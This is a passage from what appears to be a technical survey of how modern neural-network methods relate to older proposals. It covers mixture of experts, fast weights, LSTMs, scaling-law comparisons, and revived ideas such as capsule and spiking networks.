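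Hafner believes that the basic method for household robots now exists and needs only more data, computing power and refinement. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that larger models alone will reproduce the way people reason about causes and other minds. Hafner names one missing ability, predicting the outcome of a long activity without simulating every moment of it. Dreamer 4 can look back over only 9.6 seconds of video, while a person's search for a diamond takes about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

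## How much of each successful idea was in the original proposal?

An old proposal and a modern method have the same equation if renaming the symbols, or fixing a setting or two, turns the old formula into the new one. They share a principle if they solve the problem in the same way but at least one component has a different formula. Otherwise they may share only an aim. For example, von der Malsburg's 1981 theory and linear attention both form temporary links between items, but the theory has no network that learns which links to form.

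### Grading the six ideas

Residual connections, next-word prediction and linear attention each share their central equation with an early proposal. When the input gate of the 1997 LSTM cell is fully open, the cell adds new content to its old content just as a residual layer adds a correction to its input. This original cell is a closer match to the residual connection than the LSTM's forget gate, which was added later and can weaken the signal, although *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) makes the comparison with the forget gate. In next-word prediction, the training objective and the table of word vectors are the same as in 2003, while the network between them is almost entirely new.

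The 2020 linear transformer writes to its memory with the 1991 rule, except that it adds normalisation and drops a step that squeezed the fast weights. Normalisation matters a great deal. When Schlag and colleagues trained language models with the delta rule, training diverged unless they rescaled every key and query so that its entries summed to 1. The hybrid models now in use also have gates, the delta rule or both, so they share only the principle of fast weights with the 1991 network.

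The modern versions of mixture of experts, attention and world models each share a principle with the original proposal. Developers of mixture of experts kept the learned gate and the separate experts, but they replaced the loss and stopped running most of the experts for each input. Their aim also changed from preventing interference to saving computation. Attention shares a principle with its original whether its history starts in 1991, with learned keys and values but no softmax, or in 2014, with a softmax but a small network in place of the dot product.

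In the 1990 world model, gradient descent trained the controller through a model whose weights stayed fixed (Schmidhuber, *On Learning to Think*, 2015). *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) instead used an evolutionary method, which tries many slightly different controllers and moves towards the best ones. MuZero searches through possible moves. Commercial scene generators that respond only to camera movements share little with the 1990 design beyond an aim.

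| Idea | Match | Kept | Changed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (1991) | Same principle | Learned gate, separate experts | Loss; most experts do not run | Load balancing, shared experts |
| Residual connections (1991) | Same equation | Content carried forward with a weight of 1 | Layers instead of time steps; no gates | Normalisation, later parallel streams |
| Attention (1991 or 2014) | Same principle | Weighted sum of stored vectors | Rule for computing the weights | Several heads, position signals |
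| Fast weights, as linear attention (1991) | Same equation | Memory as a sum of outer products | Learned queries; no squeezing of the weights | Normalisation, gates, delta rule |
| Next-word prediction (2003) | Same equation | Objective, table of word vectors | Network between the vectors and the scores | Pieces of words as tokens, use for any text task |
| Learned world models (1990) | Same principle | Learned predictor in place of the environment | How the controller learns or plans | Compression of images |

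None of the six gets the lowest grade, but this is partly a selection effect, because historians of AI rarely call an old paper a predecessor if it shares only a goal with the modern method.

Some later papers measured what individual parts contributed. Vaswani and colleagues changed their transformer one feature at a time and tested it on English-to-German translation, where the full version scored 25.8. It scored 24.9 with one attention head instead of eight, and 24.6 without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Learned position signals worked about as well as sine waves. None of these additions alone explains the transformer's success.

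Ha and Schmidhuber tested their car-racing system with and without its old part, a recurrent network that predicted the next picture, which was an idea from 1990. With only the new part, which compressed the current picture, the controller scored 632 on average, or 788 with an extra layer. When the controller also received the recurrent network's internal state, it averaged 906, which was enough to solve the game.

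### The missing ingredients

Ideas that stayed closer to their original proposals did not necessarily succeed sooner. Linear attention uses the same equation as its original but took 34 years to reach its first large success, while mixture of experts, whose parts had changed, took 26. This suggests that much of what the original proposals lacked was methods and data that help almost any network learn, rather than better formulas.

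Initialisation sets the scale of the random weights that training starts with. Suppose a node adds up 100 inputs of typical size 1, each multiplied by a random weight of typical size 0.05. The positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum is typically about √100 × 0.05 = 0.5. Ten such layers shrink the signal to about a thousandth of its original size, whereas weights of size 0.1 keep it steady. The right scale also depends on the function each node applies to its sum. But good initialisation was not enough for very deep networks. When Srivastava and colleagues compared highway networks with well-initialised plain networks, the plain networks still got worse with depth.

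Normalisation keeps signals at a steady size throughout training. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation, so (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). According to He and colleagues, initialisation and normalisation had already made it possible to start training networks with tens of layers. Residual connections then made the extra layers useful.

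A rectified unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so the error signal passes through an active unit unchanged, whereas the logistic function passes on at most a quarter of it.

An adaptive optimiser gives every weight its own step size. The most common one, Adam, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If one weight's gradient is always 10 and another's is always 0.001, Adam moves both equally far, while plain gradient descent moves the first 10,000 times as far as the second. Vaswani and colleagues trained the transformer with Adam, but not every revival needed an adaptive optimiser. He and colleagues trained ResNet using gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

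Training in parallel makes much better use of graphics processors, and the older recurrent networks did not allow it within a sequence. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) also introduced a way to compute the gradients for linear attention without storing a copy of the memory matrix for every token.

Bigger networks could learn more because datasets had also grown. The 1991 mixture of experts learned vowels from 50 speakers. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues tested their version on a news collection of about 829 million words.

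| Ingredient | When the modern form arrived | Earlier form |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 2010 and 2015 | 1998, in a guide to backpropagation |
| Normalisation | 2015 and 2016 | 1998, centring of signals around zero |
| Rectified units | about 2010 | 1969, in a network for visual features |
| Adaptive optimisers | 2014 (Adam) | 1988, a separate learning rate for each weight |
| Parallel training on sequences | 2017 (transformer) | 1973, a parallel method for step-by-step formulas |
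| Large datasets | 2009 (ImageNet), 2013 (news text) | – |

So several of these ingredients were themselves old ideas. The 1988 method came from Robert Jacobs, who was first author on the mixture-of-experts paper three years later. The 1973 method, by Peter Kogge and Harold Stone, uses the same kind of pairwise merging as Mamba.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the success of the 2018 world model to a new toolkit with three parts. One was a variational autoencoder, a network from 2013 that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures. The others were a mixture-density network, which predicts several possible outcomes with their probabilities, and evolution strategies. Ha and Schmidhuber, who built the model, trace these two to 1994 and the 1970s. For these two, only the combination and computers fast enough to run it were new.

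### Inheritance and rediscovery

Researchers can build on an old idea, or they can rediscover it and learn of the older work later. Reference lists help distinguish these cases, but they are imperfect evidence because authors may know a work without citing it, or add a reference after finishing their own work.

Modern mixture of experts clearly builds on the earlier work. Shazeer and colleagues cite the 1991 paper and take their basic softmax gate from a 1994 paper by Jordan and Jacobs. They also list studies from the years between that used other statistical models as the experts, such as support vector machines and Gaussian processes. Researchers kept working on the idea during that time, though it had little effect on large neural networks.

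Highway networks and the 2018 world model also inherited ideas from earlier work. Srivastava and colleagues credit the LSTM as the inspiration for their gates, and Ha and Schmidhuber say they aim to distil key concepts from a series of papers published between 1990 and 2015. Next-word prediction reached GPT through a steady series of neural language models.

Hinton worked on both the original proposal and the revival of mixture of experts, and Schmidhuber did the same for highway networks and world models. These three ideas came back at least partly because people who already knew them were still active.

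ResNet is a mixed case, and the dispute over who invented residual learning is partly about how much ResNet took from the LSTM. Kaiming He and colleagues cite the LSTM for the gates in highway networks. They cite textbooks from the 1990s for shortcut connections, and they mention numerical methods that solve equations by computing corrections on a coarser or finer grid.

The 2017 transformer took attention from the 2014 translation network, not from older work with similar formulas. Of the paper's 40 references, 32 date from 2014 or later, and the oldest method among them is the LSTM. None is about fast weights, Hopfield networks or kernel regression. Bahdanau's account of the 2014 idea, quoted in Turing Post, also suggests that it arose independently. He was thinking of translation exercises at school, where his gaze had moved back and forth between the source text and the translation.

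Linear attention is the clearest rediscovery. Katharopoulos and colleagues looked for a substitute for the softmax that needed less computation and arrived at a running sum of outer products. They cite the LSTM but none of the papers on fast weights. Their model generated small colour pictures about 4,500 times as fast as a standard transformer, or about 56 times as fast as one that stored its keys and values.

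That omission is striking because Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, had already published the link to attention. They cited the work of 1987 and a 1993 paper by Schmidhuber, but noted that neither had implemented the use they had in mind. In their design, the fast weights are a sum of outer products in which older terms fade:

A(t) = λ A(t−1) + η h(t) h(t)ᵀ

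Here h is the network's state, λ sets how fast the memory fades, and η sets how strongly it stores new states. Multiplying A by the current state therefore amounts to attention over the network's earlier states, without the softmax.

Ba and colleagues tested this on strings of letters and digits. After reading "c9k8j3f1", for example, the network had to answer 9 when given the letter c. With 20 units in the recurrent layer, its error rate was 1.8 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for an LSTM. With 100 units, neither made any errors. A prominent group had revived fast weights by drawing on the earlier work, but the method was shown to work only on small tasks and did not catch on. The formula spread only after others arrived at it again from the transformer.

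An inherited idea is evidence that reading old papers helps researchers find new methods. When an idea is rediscovered, a useful formula was already in print, but the people who made it useful did not need the old paper. Before 2020, someone reading the literature of 1991 would have had little reason to pick the outer-product rule over hundreds of other proposals. Changes in terminology also make useful ideas harder to find. Schlag and colleagues list several recent lines of work that revisited fast weights under other names, including hypernetworks, dynamic convolution and lambda networks.

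Old papers can also help after a rediscovery. Once Schlag and colleagues recognised the linear transformer as a fast-weight memory, they could draw on earlier research into the limits of such memories, and they improved the model with the delta rule of 1960. Searching old papers for ways to fix a known weakness in a working method is a much narrower task than searching them for the next transformer.

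### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber argues that his group laid the foundations of modern AI in 1990 and 1991. Besides residual connections, fast weights and world models, he lists pre-training, distillation and generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns by trying to defeat another. In June 2026 he published an essay on these roots with a preface by David Ha, his co-author on the 2018 world model. akmaier reports that Ha wrote that virtually every core building block of modern systems had appeared within a few months of 1991.

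The case has solid support, because the reports have dates, anyone can check the mathematics that links fast weights to linear attention, and the computers of the time were too slow for convincing tests. Schmidhuber's group also did much of the later work on the LSTM. The group's networks won three handwriting-recognition contests in 2009, and by 2017 Facebook was using LSTMs for more than 30 billion translations a week. But "virtually every" is an overstatement. Researchers at MIT and Toronto developed mixture of experts, the design whose expert layers hold most of V4-Pro's weights, and Bengio's group in Montreal developed the neural language model of 2003.

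The main reply is that a report can anticipate a method without making it work. For akmaier, the achievement of 2017 was a particular combination of attention, several heads, position signals, normalisation and a training recipe that suited the hardware and worked on real text. In the newsletter, which was written with the help of AI, akmaier also accepts that the core computation of linear transformers was present in the early 1990s and wants the citation record to reflect that.

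Much of the disagreement comes from confusing who published a mechanism first with whose work led to today's systems. Schmidhuber's rule is that the inventor should get credit for inventing a method and the populariser for popularising it. That works well when the populariser inherited the idea, but it is harder to apply to Katharopoulos and colleagues, who seem to have invented their method independently, 29 years after it was first published, and also helped to make it popular.

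Even the date of first publication depends on which feature of an idea counts. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that memories based on outer products go back at least to 1961, but they distinguish the 1991 network because it learned which patterns to link, while the earlier memories linked given patterns by fixed rules. That distinction is reasonable, but people who date attention to 2014 are also choosing which feature counts.

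Evidence could settle some of this. Drafts, emails and interviews might show whether the researchers of the 2010s knew the older reports. Rerunning the old designs with the modern ingredients added one at a time would show how much of the success came from the original formula. It would also help to count the unsuccessful proposals in the same reports. Schmidhuber's list for 1990 and 1991 has 17 technical entries. One is the Neural Heat Exchanger, a method for training deep networks through local computations, which today's large models do not use. The more proposals a group publishes, the more likely it is that some will match later successes. This weakens any claim to have known which ideas would matter, though not a claim to have published first.

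## Would the original designs work if they were simply given more computing power?

Researchers have rerun several old designs on modern hardware, which directly tests whether slow computers were all that held them back. Most still work on small problems as their inventors reported, but computing power alone has not been enough for large tasks. The 2003 language model and the LSTM did badly when researchers only enlarged them, but came close to the transformer or overtook it after other changes.

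### Old experiments on a laptop

In May 2026 the Sutro Group, which wants to measure how much data different learning methods move inside a computer, published new versions of 111 problems from old papers. *Schmidhuber Problems* (2026) has 58 of them and *Hinton Problems* (2026) has 53. Nearly all the programs run on a laptop within five minutes.

| Papers by | Problems | Claim reproduced | Partly reproduced | Not reproduced |
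|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber and colleagues | 58 | 32 | 25 | 1 |
| Hinton and colleagues | 53 | 27 | 25 | 1 |

One of the two failures was HQ-learning, a 1997 method that divides a maze among several simple learners. In the rerun it had no clear advantage over a single learner. The other was the capsule network of 2017, which groups neurons so that each group represents a part of an object and its position. It was supposed to beat an ordinary image network by 13 percentage points on distorted handwritten digits, but it scored 2 points lower.

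Several of the successes show that a particular component matters. On a continuous stream of symbols, LSTMs with a forget gate predicted 99.7 per cent correctly in all five runs, while those without one stayed at chance. A 30-layer highway network reached 92.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.4 per cent for a plain network of the same depth.

The project judged its own reproductions, though, and some of its verdicts are generous. The Hinton catalogue counts the 1986 family-tree network as reproduced because the new version got an average of 1.9 of the four withheld facts right. It lists the original's score as two, but Hinton's two runs got four and three right. The Schmidhuber catalogue gives a "yes" to a 1989 network for detecting moving light, although the new version succeeded in 9 of 30 runs, compared with 9 of 10 originally. Its summary counts 32 reproductions, but its detailed tables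 mark 39.

A partial result often means that the rerun was too small. The fast-weight network of Ba and colleagues recalled only 38 per cent of items, which the Sutro Group attributes to a different optimiser and too little training. Some of the Schmidhuber programs replace the original game or dataset with a simplified one, and others rely on later descriptions because the original reports are hard to find. The catalogues are therefore good evidence that the mechanisms exist, but almost no evidence of whether they are useful in a model with billions of parameters.

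### The 2003 language model, enlarged and rebuilt

In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, Sun and Iyyer (2021) ran a larger test of Bengio and colleagues' model. Using WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles, they trained the model first in its original form, then enlarged, and then with modern components.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 design | 32 million | 216.0 |
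| 2003 design, enlarged | 221 million | 128.2 |
| Modernised, 1 layer | 123 million | 52.8 |
| Modernised, 4 layers | 128 million | 38.3 |
| Modernised, 16 layers | 148 million | 31.7 |
| Transformer | 148 million | 25.0 |

Training reduces a loss equal to the logarithm of the perplexity. On that scale, enlarging the old design closed 24 per cent of its gap to the transformer. Modernising it closed another 65 per cent, even though the modernised model was smaller than the enlarged one.

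Most of the new components (residual connections, layer normalisation, dropout, rectified units and the Adam optimiser) had nothing to do with language. Without residual connections, the 16-layer model had a perplexity of 660, three times that of the single-layer original. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, its perplexity was 418.5. Removing normalisation made little difference, giving a perplexity of 33.0. Using extra computing power to add layers would therefore have made the 2003 model worse without residual connections.

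One addition did concern language. The original model read five words, while the new one read 15 plus a few weighted averages of the words before those. Training sets the weights, but they depend on a word's position, whereas in attention they depend on its content. Removing these averages raised the perplexity from 31.7 to 41.9.

The transformer's remaining advantage comes mainly from its use of long-range context. The modernised 2003 model predicted better than the transformer when there were fewer than about 20 previous tokens to read. Without the averages, widening its window from 3 to 50 tokens lowered its perplexity from 87 to about 40. It then levelled off, while the transformer kept improving. Sun and Iyyer also tested both models on passages whose last word a reader can guess only from the wider context. The transformer got 30.6 per cent right and the 2003 model 0.4 per cent. On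 ordinary passages, the gap was much smaller, with the transformer at 35.8 per cent and the 2003 model at 30.5 per cent.

The old design was still useful as a component. Replacing the transformer's first attention layer with the old design's layer lowered perplexity from 25.0 to 24.1.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Recurrent networks could not make good use of more computing power, because an LSTM's gates depend on its previous output. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, a group that includes Bengio, removed this dependence from the LSTM and from the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative from 2014. Their minimal GRU is

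z_t = σ(W x_t)
h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_{t−1} + z_t · V x_t

Here x_t is the input, h_t is the state, W and V are learned matrices, and σ is the logistic function. The gate z_t is the share of the state that new content replaces. The gate and the new content depend only on the input, so the network can train in parallel the same way Mamba does.

A training step on sequences of 4,096 tokens ran 1,324 times as fast with the minimal GRU as with an ordinary GRU, and the minimal LSTM had a similar advantage over the ordinary one. The faster training took about 88 per cent more memory. All four networks used the same plain code, so the speed-up would be smaller against the highly tuned LSTM and GRU routines that most people use.

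Simplifying the GRU makes a single layer weaker. On a task that requires picking out and remembering the relevant tokens in a stream, one layer of the minimal GRU was 37 per cent accurate, because its gates depend only on the current token. Three layers were 99.5 per cent accurate. From the second layer on, the gates receive the output of the layer below, which contains information about earlier tokens.

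Feng and colleagues also trained small models to predict Shakespeare's plays letter by letter. The minimal GRU reached a loss of 1.548 after 575 training steps, and a transformer reached 1.547 after 2,000. But the plays are a tiny dataset, and the transformer eventually overfitted. The team used old graphics processors with 16 gigabytes of memory and could not run large tests. They expect the results to hold at larger scale because successful recent models have similar gates. Their experiments don't show this, but work on a larger relative of the LSTM provides better evidence.

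### What the LSTM needed

In *xLSTM*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), including Hochreiter, asked how well an LSTM could perform with billions of parameters and modern techniques. They identified three weaknesses in the LSTM: it has trouble replacing a stored value when a better one appears, each memory cell holds only a single number, and its steps can't run in parallel.

"xLSTM: Extended Long Short-Term Memory" makes stored items easier to replace by letting the LSTM's input gate grow exponentially instead of stopping at 1, and dividing the memory by a running total of the gate values. If an old item entered with a gate of 1 and a new one enters with a gate of 20, the new item makes up 20/21 of what the cell returns, so it almost replaces the old one. To increase storage, the paper replaces the single number in a memory cell with a matrix that stores outer products of values and keys.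 The layers with a matrix memory also drop the connection from the previous output, so they can process the steps of a sequence in parallel.

To find out which changes mattered, "xLSTM: Extended Long Short-Term Memory" turned an ordinary LSTM into an xLSTM one step at a time and trained each version on 15 billion tokens.

| Version | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Stack of ordinary LSTM layers | 608 million | 2,417.9 |
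| With residual connections and normalisation | 506 million | 35.5 |
| With wider layers inside each block | 506 million | 26.0 |
| With exponential gates | 427 million | 17.7 |
| With matrix memory in most layers | 408 million | 13.5 |

Two transformers of similar size, one built like GPT-3 and the other like Meta's Llama, each had a perplexity of about 14.3, and Mamba had 13.7. The first row makes the LSTM look worse than it was, because that version stacked many layers without residual connections. Google's LSTM language models of 2016 did not do this, and they worked well. Like the 16-layer version of the 2003 model, the row mainly shows that depth is harmful without residual connections. Even with them, the LSTM needed its new gates and memory to overtake the transformer.

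It is debatable whether the xLSTM architecture is still an LSTM. When every layer had a matrix memory, learned gates gave a perplexity of 13.43 and fixed decay rates gave 13.95, so the gates, the LSTM's best-known feature, contributed little. The matrix memory contributed more, and *xLSTM* acknowledges that the memory's update is equivalent to the fast weights of the early 1990s.

Running in parallel also left the network unable to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, which small ordinary LSTMs learned to do perfectly. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, xLSTMs with only matrix memories scored 0.04, about the same as a transformer. Adding layers that kept the old recurrent connection restored the perfect score, but those layers have to run step by step.

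In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), the developers, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, compared the parallel version with transformers over a much wider range. They used 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens of text. xLSTM reached a lower loss than transformers at every computing budget tested.

xLSTM's advantage over the transformer seems to come from its efficiency. The best xLSTM and the best transformer of a given size had about the same loss, but the xLSTM needed less computation because it has no softmax attention, so the same amount of computation could train a larger model. The advantage grew with the length of the text. With a 16,000-token prompt, xLSTM also took 30 to 50 per cent less time to produce its first token than a transformer of the same size.

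Beck and colleagues measured only the loss, and a model with a low loss can still recall exact details poorly. They compared xLSTM with dense transformers, not with the mixtures of experts or hybrid models that developers now release. Three of the five authors, including Hochreiter, work for NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. The study still shows that a heavily altered LSTM can keep up with transformers as computing power grows.

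### Gains that grow with scale

An unaltered LSTM falls further behind newer designs as computing power grows. The evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tried to explain an estimate by Ho and others. They estimated that, because of better algorithms alone, language models in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less computation than those of 2012 to reach the same performance.

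Gundlach and colleagues first replaced the modern components of a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Normalising before each operation instead of after it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.87. The AdamW optimiser reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with gradient descent with momentum, a newer way to encode positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5 per cent difference.

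The combined gain was smaller than these figures suggest. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55, but a transformer without any of the four needed only 1.33 times as much computation as one with all four. Components are often adapted to one another, so replacing one hurts performance by more than its share of the progress. The perplexity of 660 for the 2003 model without residual connections may also overstate how much those connections contributed.

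The second set of experiments compared three designs at many sizes: a single-layer LSTM, a "retro" transformer without the four changes, and a modern transformer. The largest had 20 to 29 million parameters. As computation increased, the two transformers improved at almost the same rate, while the LSTM improved more slowly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the computing budgets of 2017, it would need about 77 times as much.

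Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the budgets of 2023.

| Source of the gain | Computation saved by 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The second row refers to a 2022 correction, after researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured logarithmically. At small scale, the total gain would be less than 100-fold, even with generous estimates for better data and other changes the team did not test. The disadvantage of the old designs therefore looked much smaller on the computers of their time than it does now.

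The third row includes a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, taken from other studies. That is probably too low for current models, since Tian and colleagues found that the method reduced the computing needed by a factor of several, and by more at larger computing budgets.

The 2023 figures are rough because the largest runs used only about 2 × 10^17 operations, by a standard estimate, while the curves extend to 1.3 × 10^22. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling studies, finds no consensus on how far such a curve can be trusted beyond its data. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes of the LSTM and transformer curves by 25 per cent, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have been disadvantaged in training, since its error signal reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformers worked with 128. The team says better settings might narrow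 the gap.

The finding that an unaltered LSTM improves more slowly is better supported than any particular multiple. It is also compatible with the success of xLSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out of their LSTM baseline. Their comparison favours the LSTM in one respect, because it counts arithmetic but not the time a chip spends waiting for the previous step.

### How two loss curves cross

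The scaling laws in such studies usually have the form

L = E + A · C^(−α)

C is the number of training operations, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A smaller A lowers the loss at every C, and a larger α makes the loss fall faster as C grows. If one design has the smaller A and the other has the larger α, their loss curves cross.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM and A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for the modern transformer, with E = 1.9 for both. The formula then gives these losses:

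| Operations | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 8.13 | 8.50 |
| 10^13 | 7.24 | 7.23 |
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.70 |
| 10^19 | 4.02 | 3.37 |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.68 |

The LSTM has a lower loss than the transformer at 10^12 operations, the two are about equal at 10^13, and the transformer has the lower loss from there on. After 10^16 the difference in loss changes little, but the LSTM would need increasingly more computation to close it, from about 15 times the transformer's at 10^16 operations to about 220 times at 10^19.

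The crossing point is only an illustration, because the fits use runs of 10^16 operations or more. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, so models with losses around 7 or 8 have learned little, and the formula may not hold for them. The crossing point is also sensitive to the slopes. If the transformer's α were 0.087 instead of 0.093, the curves would cross at about 7 × 10^16 operations, and a researcher comparing the designs at 10^16 would have chosen the LSTM.

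A small trial can therefore lead researchers to drop an idea that would have beaten its rivals at a larger scale. They could have dropped mixture of experts for this reason, since the smallest mixtures did poorly in the experiments of Li and colleagues. A small trial can also favor an idea whose advantage shrinks or disappears at larger sizes. The fast-weight network of Ba and colleagues clearly beat an LSTM with 20 units, but not with 100.

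Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared ten designs in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) and found that the best one could change with scale. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that the standard transformer scaled better than alternatives such as Performer, an early linear-attention model, and advises caution about designs that change the transformer's core. Later in 2025, the xLSTM results showed how much such a conclusion depends on which version of an old idea researchers test.

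Comparing designs at several sizes helps, because the rate at which each improves with size may show which will perform best at larger sizes. But if the rates are nearly equal, or if a design needs a minimum size before it works at all, only large runs can show which is better. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power would make it harder both to discover better algorithms and to benefit from them.

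## Which old ideas were tried again and did not win?

Researchers have also revived old ideas that never became part of the largest models. Some lost to established methods on large tasks, some have run only at small sizes, and others are useful only in a niche or on special hardware. A poor record is much weaker evidence against an idea that nobody has tried at scale, so the size of the largest test matters.

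### Boltzmann machines and training layer by layer

In the early 1980s Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski designed the Boltzmann machine, a Hopfield network whose units switch on and off at random. The larger a unit's weighted input, the more likely it is to be on. The learning rule compares two averages:

Δw_ij = ε (⟨s_i s_j⟩_data − ⟨s_i s_j⟩_free)

Here s_i is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, and ε is the learning rate. The first average comes from running the network with its visible units fixed to the data, and the second from letting it run freely. If two units are on together 60 per cent of the time with data and 40 per cent without, the weight between them grows by 0.2ε. Learning was very slow because the network has to settle into a statistical balance before either average can be measured, and again after every change to the weights.

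Hinton later sped up the training of Boltzmann machines by removing the connections within each layer and shortening the phase in which the network runs freely, with no units held to the data. In 2006 he, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh stacked these restricted Boltzmann machines. They trained one layer on images of handwritten digits, used its activity as the data for the next layer, and fine-tuned the whole stack at the end. Its error rate of 1.25 per cent, against about 1.5 per cent for ordinary backpropagation, revived interest in deep networks.

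Layer-by-layer pretraining on unlabelled data fell out of use within a decade. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio found that networks of rectified units did not need it when labelled data were plentiful, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest a year later without it. The usual explanation is that the method mainly gave the weights a good starting point, which better initialisation and rectified units provide with almost no extra computation. GPT is still trained on unlabelled data first, but all its layers are trained together.

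### Capsule networks

Hinton argued as early as 1979 that people recognise objects as hierarchies of parts. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, built this into a network. Each group of neurons, or capsule, outputs a vector whose length stands for the probability that a part is present and whose direction stands for properties such as position and angle. Each capsule i predicts the vector of every capsule j in the next layer, and a few rounds of routing determine how much each prediction counts:

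c_ij = softmax_j(b_ij)
v_j = squash(Σ_i c_ij û_ij)
b_ij ← b_ij + û_ij · v_j

Here û_ij is the prediction and v_j is the resulting vector, which squash shortens to a length below 1. The scores b start at zero. If an eye capsule and a mouth capsule predict a face in the same position, their predictions align with the face capsule's vector, so their connections to the face capsule get stronger.

Capsule networks did well on handwritten digits but not on large collections of photographs. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best ImageNet accuracy of any capsule design was 60.07 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for the best transformers and convolutional networks. The researchers tested 121 architectures to find out why. In one network with 16 capsules per layer, an average of only 5.9 were active in the fourth layer. Capsules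 in the second and third layers sent their output to fewer than two targets on average, whatever the image, so the network had not learned to build a hierarchy of parts for each image. Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute the inactive capsules to a vanishing gradient.

This is strong evidence against the 2017 design, though not against part hierarchies in general. Capsules also have some niche uses. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) reports that capsules still performed best on toy datasets that test unfamiliar viewpoints, and *CapsBeam* (2025) uses a compressed capsule network for ultrasound imaging on a programmable chip. A related routing method reached 86.7 per cent on ImageNet in *An Algorithm for Routing Vectors in Sequences* (2022), but it only classified the output of a pretrained transformer, which probably accounted for most of the accuracy.

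### A separate memory to write to

By 1992 Das, Giles and Sun had connected a recurrent network to an external stack so that it could learn simple grammars. In 2014 Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka at DeepMind revived the idea with the neural Turing machine, which has a memory matrix. At each step a controller network controls what to erase, what to add and which rows to read. The controller selects rows softly, as attention does, either by comparing their content with a key or by moving a few rows from its last position.

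The neural Turing machine learned to copy and sort short sequences. Its 2016 successor, the differentiable neural computer, learned to follow routes through random graphs with 98.8 per cent accuracy, and could then answer questions about the London Underground. The best LSTM reached 37 per cent on a much easier stage of the training.

Neural networks that learn to write to a separate memory were hard to train and slow, since each write depends on the one before. A transformer avoids the problem by keeping an entry for every token, so it never has to learn what to write. The n-gram tables in recent models are also large separate memories, but a model can't write to them while it reads. Whether learning to write to memory would help a model with billions of parameters remains largely untested.

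### Spiking networks

A spiking neuron adds up its input over time, sends out a pulse when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets. With a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.4 per step, it fires every third step. Because its output is always 0 or 1, the receiving neuron only adds a weight or does nothing, which saves energy on chips that skip silent neurons. Ordinary graphics processors gain little from this.

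Spiking networks are hard to train because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the pulses, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers now either substitute a smooth gradient during the backward pass or start from a network that is already trained. The largest spiking language models come from the second approach. *SpikingBrain* (2025) converted existing transformer weights into models with 7 and 76 billion parameters.

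Other spiking language models have had far less training than ordinary ones. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on up to 25 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of V4-Pro's training text, with help from a teacher model. In *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026), increasing a model's size from 0.4 to 1 billion parameters raised its question-answering score only from 28.4 to 29.0 per cent. Training the larger model on 0.5 billion tokens instead of 0.1 billion added 1.9 points, so a lack of training may explain why size helped so little. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) examines how such models improve with scale.

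### Learning without backpropagation

Backpropagation makes each layer store its activity and wait for the error signal to return through all later layers. This takes a lot of memory, and analogue circuits and brains have no obvious way to do it. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, including predictive coding, which began as a 1999 theory of the visual cortex by Rao and Ballard. It gives a network the energy

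E = ½ Σ_k ‖h_k − f_k(h_{k−1})‖²

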